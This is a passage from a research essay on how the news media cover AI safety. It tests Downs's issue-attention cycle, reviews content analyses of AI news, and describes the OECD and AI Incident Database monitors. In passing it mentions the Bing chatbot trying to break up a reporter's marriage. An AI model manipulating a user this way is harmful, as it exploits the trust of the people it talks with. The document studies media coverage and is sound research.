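That figure is less reliable than it looks. One of the five areas was education, but by their own counts changes in education peaked in the 1970s, so there was no later decade to compare. They left out housing, which peaked in the 1940s. The periods before and after the peaks also differ in length. The table below gives their counts per year for the five areas that have data on both sides of the peak.

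| Policy area | Peak decade | Changes per year before the peak decade | Changes per year after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 1940s | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| International affairs | 1940s | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Housing and urban affairs | 1940s | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Welfare | 1960s | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Transportation | 1960s | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Activity was higher afterwards in three areas and lower in two. The largest increase was in defence, where the Cold War is a more obvious explanation than a cycle of public attention. Downs may still be right that attention settles above its old level, but these data are weak evidence for it.

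The study is more useful for understanding what happens after a peak. In commerce, successions made up 38% of the changes in the 1930s and 76% in the 1940s, so the government spent the second decade largely reworking what it had built in the first. Once an agency exists, its staff and clients will defend it, and nobody has to argue anymore that the government should deal with the problem. Peters and Hogwood pointed out that Downs had not made clear whether the public learns the cost of a solution before or after the government acts. If the public learns afterwards, the agencies already exist, and they do not close just because people lose interest.

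Peters and Hogwood then compared the peaks in reorganisation with 79 Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. In seven of twelve policy areas, reorganisation peaked in the same decade as public concern, and in four it peaked in the following decade. Reorganisation peaked first only in welfare. This suggests that governments respond to public concern, but a comparison by decade is far too coarse to detect a cycle that lasts weeks or months, as a news story does.

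### Contaminated corn in the newspapers

Newspaper articles allow a more direct test. Nisbet and Huge (2006), in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, analysed 767 news and opinion articles about genetically modified crops that appeared in the New York Times and the Washington Post between 1978 and 2004. Coverage rose slightly to 31 articles in 1987, stayed below 20 a year through most of the 1990s, and peaked in 2000.

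The main cause of the 2000 peak was StarLink, a genetically modified corn that American regulators had approved only for animal feed because of concern that it might cause allergic reactions in people. Larry Bohlen, an environmentalist, suspected that it had got into human food and sent taco shells to a laboratory, which found traces of the corn. He then searched a newspaper database for a reporter who might be interested and chose Marc Kaufman of the Washington Post. Kaufman's story ran on page two on September 18, 2000. Kraft recalled the shells four days later, and other companies later recalled millions of boxes of similar products.

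In December, news reports revealed that the Environmental Protection Agency had known as early as 1997 that StarLink was in the food supply. Aventis, the company that developed the corn, dismissed three senior executives of its crop division. The story had the makings of a scandal, with a possible cover-up, a familiar food and a risk to anyone who ate it, but the two newspapers printed only eight front-page articles on plant biotechnology in 2000. Nisbet and Huge found 155 articles on the subject that year, compared with 463 on the safety of Firestone tyres and 774 on Elián González, a Cuban boy at the centre of a custody dispute.

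Nisbet and Huge attributed this partly to who made decisions about biotechnology. Since 1986 the government had left those decisions to regulatory agencies, which considered short-term risks to health and the environment but excluded wider social and ethical objections. Congress and the White House seldom got involved. Arguments about modified crops therefore tended to be technical, and reporters had few political fights to cover.

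Editors also gave the story mostly to specialists. Between 2000 and 2002, business reporters wrote 32% of the articles on plant biotechnology, while political and general reporters wrote 12%. Newspapers employ more political reporters than science writers and give politics more space. A political reporter can also follow a bill from introduction to final vote, while a business reporter often has to wait for the next recall or merger. The timing was also unlucky, since the StarLink story broke during a very close presidential race and continued through the dispute over the Florida vote count.

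By contrast, the same two papers published nearly 500 articles on stem cell research in 2001. Political and general reporters wrote a quarter of them. Nisbet and Huge scored each article from 0 to 2 for how far it treated its subject as a contest between political players. Stem cell coverage averaged 1.02, compared with 0.47 for biotechnology coverage in the StarLink years.

This comparison can't show that different reporters would have turned StarLink into a scandal. Editors may have sent political reporters to cover stem cells because politicians were already fighting about them. Still, StarLink suggests that bad news about a large company doesn't automatically become a scandal. Changes to AI safety frameworks are also technical, and a company can make them without a legislative vote. If Nisbet and Huge are right, such changes may stay on the business and technology pages even when they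 are serious.

Nisbet and Huge concluded that their data fit Downs's general expectations. The number of articles did rise and fall, but in polls Americans' concern about plant biotechnology remained minimal throughout, with no sign of the public enthusiasm that Downs described. The fall in coverage must therefore have had some cause other than a loss of public interest.

The Human Genome Project is a similar case. Articles about genome research fell from 324 in 2000 to 80 in 2004, and Nisbet and Huge attributed the decline to the end of a race between two teams of scientists. Once both teams had published their results, reporters no longer had a contest to write about. This explanation doesn't depend on people realizing that the research was too expensive, as they do in Downs's cycle when they learn what solving a problem would cost.

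### Who loses interest first

Downs attributed the decline in attention mainly to the public, which loses interest in a problem once it learns the cost of solving it. The political scientist Danny Hayes thought the decline starts with journalists. In a passage quoted in The Monkey Cage's *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012), he wrote that a shooting brings a flood of coverage of gun policy, but reporters move on to fresher stories unless something new happens, and the public then turns to other things too. Hayes added that journalists find it hard to write a compelling story about a consensus, so a policy that everyone supports may disappear from the news faster than one that people fight over.

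Coverage alone often cannot show which account is right. The British broadcaster Sky started a daily climate programme in April 2021, before that November's United Nations climate conference in Glasgow, and cut it back after a year. In *Has the latest climate change issue-attention cycle peaked?*, Hulme (2022) asked whether viewers had come to care less about the climate or had more urgent worries, such as the cost of living and the war in Ukraine, two explanations that a count of programmes cannot distinguish.

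Barkemeyer and Holt (2011), in *Media coverage of sustainable development issues*, studied 112 newspapers around the world and compared Downs's cycle with "punctuated equilibrium", in which attention stays steady for a long time and then jumps to a new level. Coverage of climate change went through a series of cycles, while coverage of sustainable development rose in steps and did not return to its earlier lows. Downs also expected attention to remain above its starting level, so the two patterns differ mainly in whether attention falls steeply after the peak.

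Issues within a broad subject may also fade at different speeds. *Public attention, social media, and the Edward Snowden saga* traces a year of Twitter posts after Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the extent of American government surveillance. Attention varied widely between specific issues and was associated with how much the traditional media mentioned each one. "AI safety" is at least as broad as "surveillance", so a single curve for the whole subject could hide a short burst of interest in one chatbot and a steady rise in interest in a particular kind of harm.

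In 2015 Gupta and Jenkins-Smith collected three further criticisms of Downs. The first is that he proposed too many stages. Downs wrote that the stage in which people learn the cost passes almost imperceptibly into the decline, and a count of articles can't separate the two stages. A simpler version with a rise, a fall and a new resting level would be easier to test, but it would leave out his explanation for the fall, which is the most distinctive part of the theory.

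The second criticism is that Downs ignored how linked issues can raise or lower attention to one another. This is a little unfair, since he did say that parts of an old problem may become attached to a new one, but he thought this happened mainly after interest had faded. Campaigners try to make such links much earlier. Nisbet and Huge describe how critics of genetically modified crops connected them to childhood obesity, animal welfare and the survival of family farms. Someone worried about AI safety might similarly connect it to child protection or jobs, which would make it hard to decide which issue an article belongs to.

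The third criticism, that Downs neglected how new institutions can sustain attention, is the most damaging. Downs recognised that agencies outlast the public alarm that led to their creation, but he saw them mostly as remnants of it. An agency that publishes an annual report or holds hearings also gives journalists new stories. The reorganisations that Peters and Hogwood counted in commerce after the 1930s show how much activity can continue after a government sets up organisations to deal with a problem.

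### Predictions for AI coverage

Downs's theory is useful for studying AI safety coverage only if some pattern of coverage would count against it. Each of the four predictions below could prove false. The cut-offs are arbitrary, but whoever runs the tests should set them and choose the issues before counting any articles.

1. Coverage of an AI harm will fall steeply after its peak and settle above its old level. Take a harm such as suicides linked to chatbots, and measure its share of all articles about AI, so that the general growth of AI news cannot produce the result. Compare the year before the first widely reported case with the second year after the busiest month. The prediction fails if the later share is no higher than the earlier one, or if it is still more than half of the share in the busiest month.

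2. Articles will start to discuss the cost of a remedy before coverage declines. Coders would record whether each article mentions what restrictions on AI might cost, such as slower products, lost investment or a lead for foreign rivals. The share of articles that do so should rise while the total is still high. If the total falls first, or the share never rises, then Downs's explanation is wrong for that issue, even if the curve has the right shape.

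3. Harms that a minority suffers will fade faster than those that most people feel. Surveys can establish beforehand how many people say that each problem affects them, with Downs's 15% as the dividing line. Fake sexual images might fall below it and higher electricity bills above it. Researchers would then count the months each issue takes to drop to half its peak coverage. The prediction fails if the issues below the line last as long as those above it.

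4. Document changes will be more likely to make the news after a surge of alarm about AI than before it. Downs thought that a problem which had once become prominent would keep getting more attention, and if this extends to dry material, editors should become readier to run a story about a deleted commitment. Using a list such as Zhu's, with each change rated for seriousness in advance, researchers would compare the share of equally serious changes that reached the news in the year before the surge and in the second year after it. If that share does not rise, the surge left no lasting interest in what companies promise.

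## Content analyses: what AI news is about

Testing Downs's predictions, or the claim that victims and scandals dominate AI safety coverage, requires content analysis, in which researchers record what each of a large number of articles is about. Researchers were applying it to AI news well before ChatGPT, but *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, notes that there is still fairly little large-scale work. Most studies measure whether articles are favourable to AI or which risks they mention, so they provide only indirect evidence on the claim about victims and scandals.

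### How a content analysis works

Researchers select a sample of articles by outlet, date and search term. They write a codebook, which lists categories and the rules for using them, and coders apply it to each article.

*Covering AI in Danish business* (Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg, 2026) gives an unusually frank account of how hard it is to code articles consistently. The three Danish journalists who wrote it began by coding the same ten articles separately. All three agreed on whether an article was relevant in 80% of cases, on its main category in 50%, and on its tone in only 25%. Tone was graded on a five-point scale, and they couldn't agree where "weakly positive" ended and "strongly positive" began. They cut the scale to three points and the nine categories to six, and agreement improved when they coded the same ten articles again. They had just discussed those articles, however,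 so some of the improvement may have come from memory.

Raw agreement can also mislead when a category is rare. If two coders each pick 10% of articles at random and label them as being about regulation, they will still agree on 82% of the articles, mostly because both left the label off. Researchers therefore report coefficients such as kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which are 0 when coders agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. If these two coders instead agreed on 91% of the articles, kappa would be 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. Researchers usually hope for a coefficient of about 0.8.

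Language models now do much of the coding because they can process tens of thousands of articles. Researchers check the model's coding against a human-coded sample, often using an F1 score. This combines precision (what share of the articles the model put in a category belong there) with recall (what share of the articles that belong there the model found). A perfect score is 1.

A model that does well with one codebook may do badly with another. In their study of six countries, Allaham and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort harms into seven categories, and it scored 0.90. In the same researchers' study of 27 countries, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), the model chose among 31 detailed categories and scored only 0.60, even after the researchers had merged them into 12. Two human coders had agreed almost perfectly on the detailed categories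 (alpha = 0.97), so the categories were clear enough to people.

The choice of method can reverse a result. In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025), human coders and software analysed coverage from eight Swiss, German, British and American newspapers between November 2020 and November 2022. The software detected names and clusters of related words. The most common frame under both methods was progress, which covers AI's practical uses and dangers, but the human coders rated it mostly favourable to AI and the software rated it mostly unfavourable. The human coders attributed 63% of the frames to journalists and 3% to politicians, while the software attributed 15% to journalists and 33% to politicians. The software counted people who were the grammatical subjects of sentences, so a politician could count as a speaker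 without saying anything about AI. It mostly missed journalists because they rarely name themselves in their own articles.

Even with perfect coding, a content analysis misses events that nobody reported. It normally counts a front-page story with millions of readers and a short item in the business section as one article each. It also can't establish whether the articles were accurate or whether anyone believed them.

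### Business news before ChatGPT

The British study *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) found that nearly 60% of AI news articles were industry-related. It covered 760 articles published by six outlets over eight months, according to Silicon Republic's *Should we believe the hype?* A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

American newspapers had a similar emphasis. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) analysed 399 articles that five newspapers published between 2009 and 2018. Business was the main topic of about 35% of the articles and came up in 66%. People from companies were sources in 65% of the articles, and scientists in 29%.

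Chuan and her co-authors also distinguished episodic coverage, which presents an issue through a single case, from thematic coverage, which deals with the general condition behind it. They classed 61% of the articles as episodic and 27% as thematic. Business articles were especially likely to be episodic, while articles about policy or about threats from AI were more likely to be thematic. Because a product launch is also a single case, the typical case in these newspapers was probably a company's new product rather than a person whom AI had harmed. The large share of episodic articles therefore does not necessarily show that individual victims crowd out drier subjects.

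### Which harms the news reports

The six-country study by Allaham and colleagues is the most detailed account of the harms reported in AI news. They collected links to 178,172 articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 but could retrieve only 31,252 (17.5%), because the others had disappeared or required a subscription or registration. They then used GPT-4o to identify negative effects of AI systems in each article, and found 36,793 in 12,385 articles. Those articles were about 40% of the ones retrieved, so most of the retrieved articles reported no harm.

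The table gives the share of articles on four kinds of harm, among the articles that reported any. An article could report several kinds.

| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxicity | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
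| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

Failures and limitations of AI systems appeared in 20.0% of the American articles and 21.4% of the Israeli ones, the two highest shares. Within this very broad category, left-wing American outlets wrote mostly about unreliable products, such as chatbots whose guardrails break easily, while right-wing outlets concentrated on systems that might escape human control or wipe out humanity.

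The least common category was human-computer interaction, which includes unsafe use of AI and excessive reliance on it, and appeared in 9.3% of the articles. Deaths that families blame on chatbots would probably belong here, so the low figure counts against the idea that victims dominate the coverage. But the sample ends in October 2024, before most of the lawsuits over such deaths, and the share may have grown a lot since then.

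Other categories contain victims too. In the discrimination category, for example, left-wing outlets reported the wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when facial recognition software identified her as a suspected carjacker. Right-wing outlets reported that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour. Both stories count as the same kind of harm, although the first is about a harmed person and the second is about a bad output that anyone can see.

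Political differences were large in some categories. Discrimination and toxicity appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-wing American outlets and 24.9% of those from left-wing ones. The discrimination that right-wing outlets described was often the suppression of conservative opinion. Malicious use appeared in 43.1% of right-wing articles and 36.2% of left-wing ones. Socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared in 25.7% of right-wing articles, compared with 40.2% for centre-right outlets, the highest share of any group. However, right-wing outlets supplied fewer than 500 of the 7,893 American articles, so a few prolific websites could have had a big effect on these figures.

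### Whether reporters repeat industry claims

Critics often complain that journalists repeat what AI companies tell them. Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute, made this argument. He thought the computer scientist Timnit Gebru was largely right to accuse news organisations of hyping AI in every boom without checking what they wrote in the last one. He also cited Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues' review of 30 studies, which found that coverage mostly evaluated AI positively and framed it in economic terms.

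The evidence from leading American newspapers is more mixed. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) coded 208 articles published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Benefits were more prominent than costs in 46% of the articles, and costs were more prominent in 37%. Over half mentioned AI's technical shortcomings. Grand promises about AI were rare and usually took up a sentence or two linked to someone from the industry. Remarks that AI had failed to live up to earlier promises were more common.

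The tone depended heavily on whom the reporters cited.

| Sources cited in the article | Number of articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the AI product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| No invested people | 41 | 12% | 71% |

"Invested" here includes university researchers who discussed systems they were developing themselves. The subject of an article could explain both its sources and its tone, so a link between the two doesn't show that developers talk reporters into writing favourable articles. A reporter covering a new product will ask its makers what it does, but one covering a biased algorithm may not cite its developers.

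Some reporters also criticised a product when they cited only its makers. Drawbacks were more prominent than benefits in 38% of these articles in the New York Times, compared with 7% in the Wall Street Journal. A count of industry sources therefore gives only a rough idea of how often journalists accept what those sources say.

The Wall Street Journal was also the most favourable of the three overall. Benefits were more prominent in 58% of its articles, against 38% in the New York Times and 29% in the Washington Post. Allaham and colleagues excluded paywalled articles from their sample, so they may have overestimated how often the press reports harm if other subscription papers for business readers resemble the Journal.

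The type of outlet mattered in Denmark as well. Vestergaard and two other journalists coded 498 articles from 2025, judging tone by the headline and subheading, and found 47% positive, 32% neutral and 21% negative. In the trade press, 54% of articles were positive and 11% negative, compared with 38% and 34% in national news media. The largest category, at 33%, was business strategy and market position. This is weak evidence about AI news in general, because the journalists searched only for articles about AI in Danish companies.

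German newspapers also seem less enthusiastic than the complaint implies. *German News Coverage of Communicative AI* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a conference paper by Matthias Kast and Martin Bürger on about 3,800 articles from November 2022 to July 2024. Talk of progress did not dominate overall, although it often appeared alongside people from industry. Politicians and scientists often appeared alongside talk of risk.

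A newspaper can question individual products and still accept the industry's view of the future. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied the New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found that all three papers often treated AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as undecided. Magalhães disagreed that journalists had systematically hyped AI, but he thought that presenting it as inevitable had served large technology companies. He also thought the papers should have given more space to people who want to resist the technology.

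So the evidence supports the complaint well for the trade press and for the prominence of industry sources, whatever the reasons for that prominence, but less well for the tone of national newspapers. None of these studies recorded whether reporters had checked what companies told them. A direct test would record, for each factual claim by a company, whether the reporter checked it, looked for another opinion or simply repeated it.

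### Whether coverage spreads panic

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who researches media coverage of technology, makes nearly the opposite complaint in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. She argues that after ChatGPT's release, the press flooded readers with predictions of human extinction and rarely explained which movements and donors had promoted the idea. Her examples include a June 2023 Time cover that read "THE END OF HUMANITY". She also cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023, only 13% of which concerned helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI.

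Extinction is nevertheless a small part of AI news. In the 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues found existential risks, including loss of control over AI, in 7.2% of the articles that reported any harm and in fewer than 3% of all the articles retrieved. Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, appeared in 50.6% of the articles that reported harm. GPT-4o, which classified the articles, made many mistakes, but the researchers kept only categories in which it had found at least 70% of the cases that people had identified. Even if it missed 30% of the articles on existential risk and never wrongly added one, the 7.2% would rise only to about 10%.

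The general tone of American coverage doesn't suggest a special panic about AI either. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East between January 2022 and September 2024. Two language models rated the tone of 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 others. In North America, they rated 33.1% of the AI articles as negative, which was more than twice the share in any other region but lower than the 40.8% for other North American articles.

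Piper and Pearman took their comparison articles from those that had turned up in a search for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" but had some other main subject. These articles are not a random sample of other news, since most coverage of murders and football matches would be missing. The comparison shows only that articles centred on AI were less negative than articles that mention it in passing or use "AI" to mean Air India.

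Piper and Pearman also asked the models what lesson each article conveyed. North American AI articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those elsewhere to contain a lesson about caution, such as scepticism or risk. The gap fell to 5.0 points when they compared articles of similar tone. They concluded that much of the caution reflects the generally negative style of North American news. This may be right, but a warning about AI will usually sound negative, so adjusting for tone may remove some of the concern about AI that they wanted to measure.

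Weiss-Blatt could reply that an average over nearly three years hides a few frantic months in 2023 and doesn't reflect how many people read each article. A Guardian journalist said the paper's piece on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as its piece on best-case scenarios. If 5% of articles predicted disaster and each attracted five times as many readers as an ordinary article, they would account for about 21% of all readings. Weiss-Blatt's impression and the low counts could therefore both be accurate.

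One of her examples of a popular alarming story is a conversation the New York Times published in February 2023, in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to break up the reporter's marriage. Microsoft's chief technology officer later called it one of the most-read stories in the paper's history. The story was about a visible bad output, the kind that is supposed to dominate safety news, and had little to do with extinction. If such stories do dominate, it may be by readership, which content analyses seldom measure, rather than by number of articles.

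Her point about missing context would be easier to check. Coders could take every article that quotes a warning about extinction and record whether it mentions the speaker's funders or affiliations. They could do the same for articles that quote company executives, to find out whether reporters treat the two groups differently.

### Whether coverage neglects safety practice

The published numbers are of little use for judging the complaint that reporters neglect safety practice, meaning what developers promise, what they test and whether they keep their word. Vicsek and colleagues found concerns about power, regulation and oversight in 27% of their articles, but these could be concerns about proposed laws or about companies' own policies. The Danish category "Regulation and frameworks" covered 18% of the articles in national media and 6% in the trade press. One article in this category described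 the internal AI rules of the drug maker Novo Nordisk. The category also included articles about legislation and data security, so its size is a poor measure of interest in companies' own rules.

None of the content analyses above has categories for the five types of event. The table shows how two of the coding schemes would probably handle an example of each type.

| Event | Allaham and colleagues (six countries) | Zai and colleagues |
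|---|---|---|
| Grok praises Hitler | Discrimination and toxicity | Progress (unfavourable) or technical uncertainty |
| A family sues over a suicide | Human-computer interaction | Progress (unfavourable) or public accountability |
| OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman | Left out, unless the article also describes a harm | Possibly no frame about AI |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Left out, unless the article also describes a harm | Public accountability |
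| Google releases a model without a model card | Left out, unless the article also describes a harm | Public accountability |

The six-country study recorded only the effects of AI systems, not company actions such as deleting a promise. An article about Anthropic's pledge would appear in the results only if it also mentioned an effect, such as that a model might help someone make a biological weapon. It would then count as a story about malicious use, and the results would not show that it was about the pledge. Stories about scandals and evaluation gaps would be hidden in the same way. A low share for any of these three topics would therefore be partly due to the study's design.

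Zai and colleagues would probably keep the last two events but file both under public accountability. That frame also includes calls for new laws and for teaching people digital skills, so a large share of coverage in that frame would not show that reporters examine safety frameworks.

The 27-country study came closer, because its two human coders created separate categories for safety risks and AI governance when the existing list of risks did not cover some concerns in the articles. But the researchers reported results only for the six of their 12 broad groups that GPT-4o recognised well enough, and neither category was in those six. They could have had people code the remaining groups by hand, but with 47,731 summaries of harms this would have taken a very long time.

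A few studies focus largely on one type of event. Chung, Bernier and Hudon reviewed reports of mental health crises associated with chatbots and recorded how severe each outcome was, how vulnerable the user had been and what the article said about the cause. According to Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health*, they found 71 articles about 36 cases. Because they looked only for such cases, their study can show how reporters write about people who were harmed, but not what share of AI news is about them.

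The nearest equivalent for documents is *Multifocal analysis of narratives and representations of the European AI Act* (Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez, 2026), which examines Spanish newspapers' coverage of the European Union's AI law. Coverage of a law is a poor guide to coverage of a company's policy, because no parliament votes on a company's policy.

Newer work doesn't fill the gap. *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies* (Graves-Sandriman, 2026) examines British news about big data and generative AI and uses four broad categories: conceptualisation, newness, user experience and evaluation. "Evaluation" there means a judgement of the technology, not a safety test. *Perceptions of AI* (2026), by the media-monitoring company CARMA, covers 6,006 more recent articles, from the first half of 2026, but the subjects it singles out include military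 AI, a backlash among young people and the influence of chief executives, each of which overlaps with more than one of the five types.

So both halves of the claim remain largely unmeasured. Testing rarity would require an outside record, but researchers could test dominance with news archives alone. The result would depend on how broadly they defined safety news. If the definition includes job losses and environmental damage, those subjects probably outnumber all five types of event together. If it includes only failures of AI systems and the companies that build them, victims and scandals are much more likely to dominate.

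Finding the rarer types would also take care. Suppose that 1% of 12,000 articles are about document changes, and that a language model finds all 120 of them but wrongly adds 1% of the others. It will flag about 239 articles, about half of them wrongly, so document changes will look twice as common as they are. Two people can read 239 articles in a few days and remove the mistakes. They should also read a random sample of the unflagged articles, since a real model would miss some document changes.

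## Counts over time: incident monitors and surges of coverage

Most content analyses pool months or years of articles, so they describe what AI news contains better than how it changes. Two public databases track AI harms continuously. Software does most of the compiling for one and people compile the other, but both take their events from the press. They are therefore weak evidence of how much harm AI does, and better evidence of which harms reporters notice.

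### Inside the OECD monitor

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor starts with news from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event into clusters. According to the OECD, the monitor retrieves the clusters tagged with concepts such as machine learning, facial recognition or self-driving cars. It analyses about 1,000 clusters a day.

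GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, then screens a summary of each cluster and discards clusters that seem unrelated to any harm. The larger GPT-4o labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. Both models then label the individual articles, and the cluster takes the most common label among them. For example, if a summary suggests an incident but two of the cluster's three articles describe a hazard, the monitor records a hazard. Another model writes a title and summary, adds details such as the type of harm, and checks whether the new entry belongs with any of the ten most similar existing ones.

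The monitor adds articles to an entry for only four days after the event, a window the OECD chose to catch the peak of coverage. The OECD warns that the monitor is likely to record a later article as a separate event. If a family sues a chatbot company over a death in March and a court rules in November, the ruling may produce a second entry for the same death. The monitor also can't be used to measure how long a story lasts, because a story that runs for four days can have the same number of articles as one that runs for four months.

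Because the monitor depends on the press, its entries could double if AI harmed twice as many people or if editors put twice as many reporters on the subject. The OECD acknowledges that the entries are a subset of all incidents, and the monitor is described on its front page as an "automated media discourse monitor". The OECD plans to add public submissions, court rulings and regulators' decisions, which would make the monitor less dependent on the press.

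### When a weakened safeguard counts as a hazard

The OECD's category of hazards covers events that could plausibly lead to harm, which can include the weakening of a safeguard. *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an entry from August 2026, records that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups. The automated explanation for the hazard label was that losing dedicated oversight plausibly makes future harm more likely. The same argument would apply to many deleted commitments, if an outlet reported them.

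Warnings about AI can count as hazards too. *Anthropic CEO Advocates Stronger AI Regulation Amid Potential Risks* (2026) covers Dario Amodei's call for mandatory outside testing, and *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) covers Jacob Coxon's resignation. Neither event harmed anyone. A high hazard count for a month may therefore reflect frequent warnings from well-known people.

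The monitor may not count other policy news as an incident or a hazard. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. One Arabic-language article about the order appears under *Trump Orders Immediate Halt to Anthropic AI Use in U.S. Federal Agencies* (2026) with the label "Complementary Information", which means it described a response to AI rather than an incident or hazard. A report on a deleted commitment could be labelled either a hazard or Complementary Information, depending on how it is written. The software could identify a plausible harm if the reporter explains that the deleted test was meant to catch a model that could help build a biological weapon, but it may not if the reporter writes only about company policy. A count of document changes based on the monitor would therefore partly reflect how reporters wrote about them.

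### The AI Incident Database

Volunteers submit and editors collect news reports for the AI Incident Database, which groups reports of the same event into one entry. In a TIME article, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Booth (2026) reported that incidents grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024 and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny. Journalists cover only some incidents, and only some of those reach the database.

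The choice of starting year may exaggerate the growth. In *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) found that the database took in fewer reports in 2022, which they attributed to a limitation in data collection. Unless the editors have since filled the gap, any trend that begins in 2022 starts from an artificially low count.

The database's editors do add events they missed earlier. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 109 entries added between February and April 2026. Many covered older events, including a series of deepfake health advertisements in Croatia and Bulgaria from 2024, which Atherton found by searching the Balkan press. A graph by date of entry would show a surge of Balkan scams in the spring of 2026 that never took place. A graph by date of event avoids this mistake but undercounts recent months, because the editors haven't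 yet found all the incidents from that period.

The 109 entries included 22 on deepfake scams and other consumer fraud, 16 on political misinformation, 11 on sexual abuse with synthetic images, and nine on chatbots and risks such as self-harm or emotional dependence. Atherton sorted the entries into eleven groups, none of them for altered safety frameworks or missing tests. Anthropic's pause pledge ended during those three months, but its end has no obvious place in a database of harms.

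### More incidents, but no larger share of AI news

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) is the fullest study of how these harms have moved in and out of the news. The number of incidents in the monitor has risen, but their share of all AI news has fallen, according to the monitor's front page, so AI news as a whole must have grown faster. The OECD team described the share as stable in a conference talk in January 2026, so the decline was probably small.

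The simplest explanation for the rising count is that outlets published more about AI of every kind, including incidents. If the count reflected growing alarm, with reporters becoming more interested in harm than in the rest of AI, the share of AI coverage about incidents should also have risen, but it did not.

The rise itself is less certain for two reasons. In November 2024 the monitor switched from older machine-learning methods to language models, and the OECD has been relabelling earlier entries to match. If the relabelling was incomplete, some of the increase comes from the change of method. The OECD's description of its method also gives two different totals for incidents and hazards combined, about ten a day in one place and about 30 in another.

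The study sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds three patterns in how the themes' shares of the total changed. The shares for synthetic media and child safety rose, while those for self-driving cars and privacy declined. Reports about elections, chatbots and war came in bursts.

However, a theme's share can fall while its coverage grows. If a theme makes up 20% of 100 incidents a month in one year and 10% of 300 a month a few years later, its share has halved but its monthly count has risen from 20 to 30. A "declining" theme may have grown more slowly than the others, and readers could have been seeing more stories about it each year.

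Data from the AI Incident Database partly support this account. Chen and her co-authors found that robots and self-driving cars were prominent between 2015 and 2018, and that robots then faded while self-driving cars were still the largest cluster at the start of 2022. Reports about ChatGPT and other generative AI surged in 2023. Booth reported that incidents involving deepfake video have since outnumbered those involving self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined. Two databases with different methods therefore show the same shift in attention from vehicles to synthetic media. They aren't independent measures of harm, though, since a change in what editors wanted would affect both.

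Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT FutureTech, is working with others on a way to interpret such counts using ideas from disease surveillance. Epidemiologists have a similar problem when more testing uncovers more cases. They can check what share of tests came back positive, and the nearest equivalent here is the share of AI stories that report harm. But the comparison is loose, because news outlets choose stories partly for being interesting, which is not how laboratories choose samples.

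### ChatGPT and the extinction warnings

AI news had grown quickly before ChatGPT. Fast and Horvitz, in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), studied 30 years of articles and found that both optimistic and pessimistic coverage had climbed steeply since 2009. Optimistic articles were two to three times as common as pessimistic ones throughout. A later study by Nguyen and Hekman found that coverage peaked in 2018 and then declined.

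The next surge, after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, was much larger. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected articles from 18 popular English-language news sites for the six months on either side of the release. Their abstract describes a tenfold rise in media attention, but the monthly averages they report rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold.

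Even that may be too high. Ryazanov and his co-authors found the articles through Google in about June 2023, and noted signs that Google favours recent pages. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in their sample came from before ChatGPT. Fox may have ignored AI until then, or the search may have missed its older articles. They thought such biases did not seriously damage the results.

They also used software to detect language about danger, such as words for warning, risk or crime, in sentences that mention AI. The share of articles with such language rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Applied to the monthly averages, those percentages imply that the number of these articles grew more than sevenfold, from about 50 a month before ChatGPT to 377 after. Nearly all of that growth came from the larger total number of articles. Had the share stayed at 37.7%, there would still have been about 317 a month.

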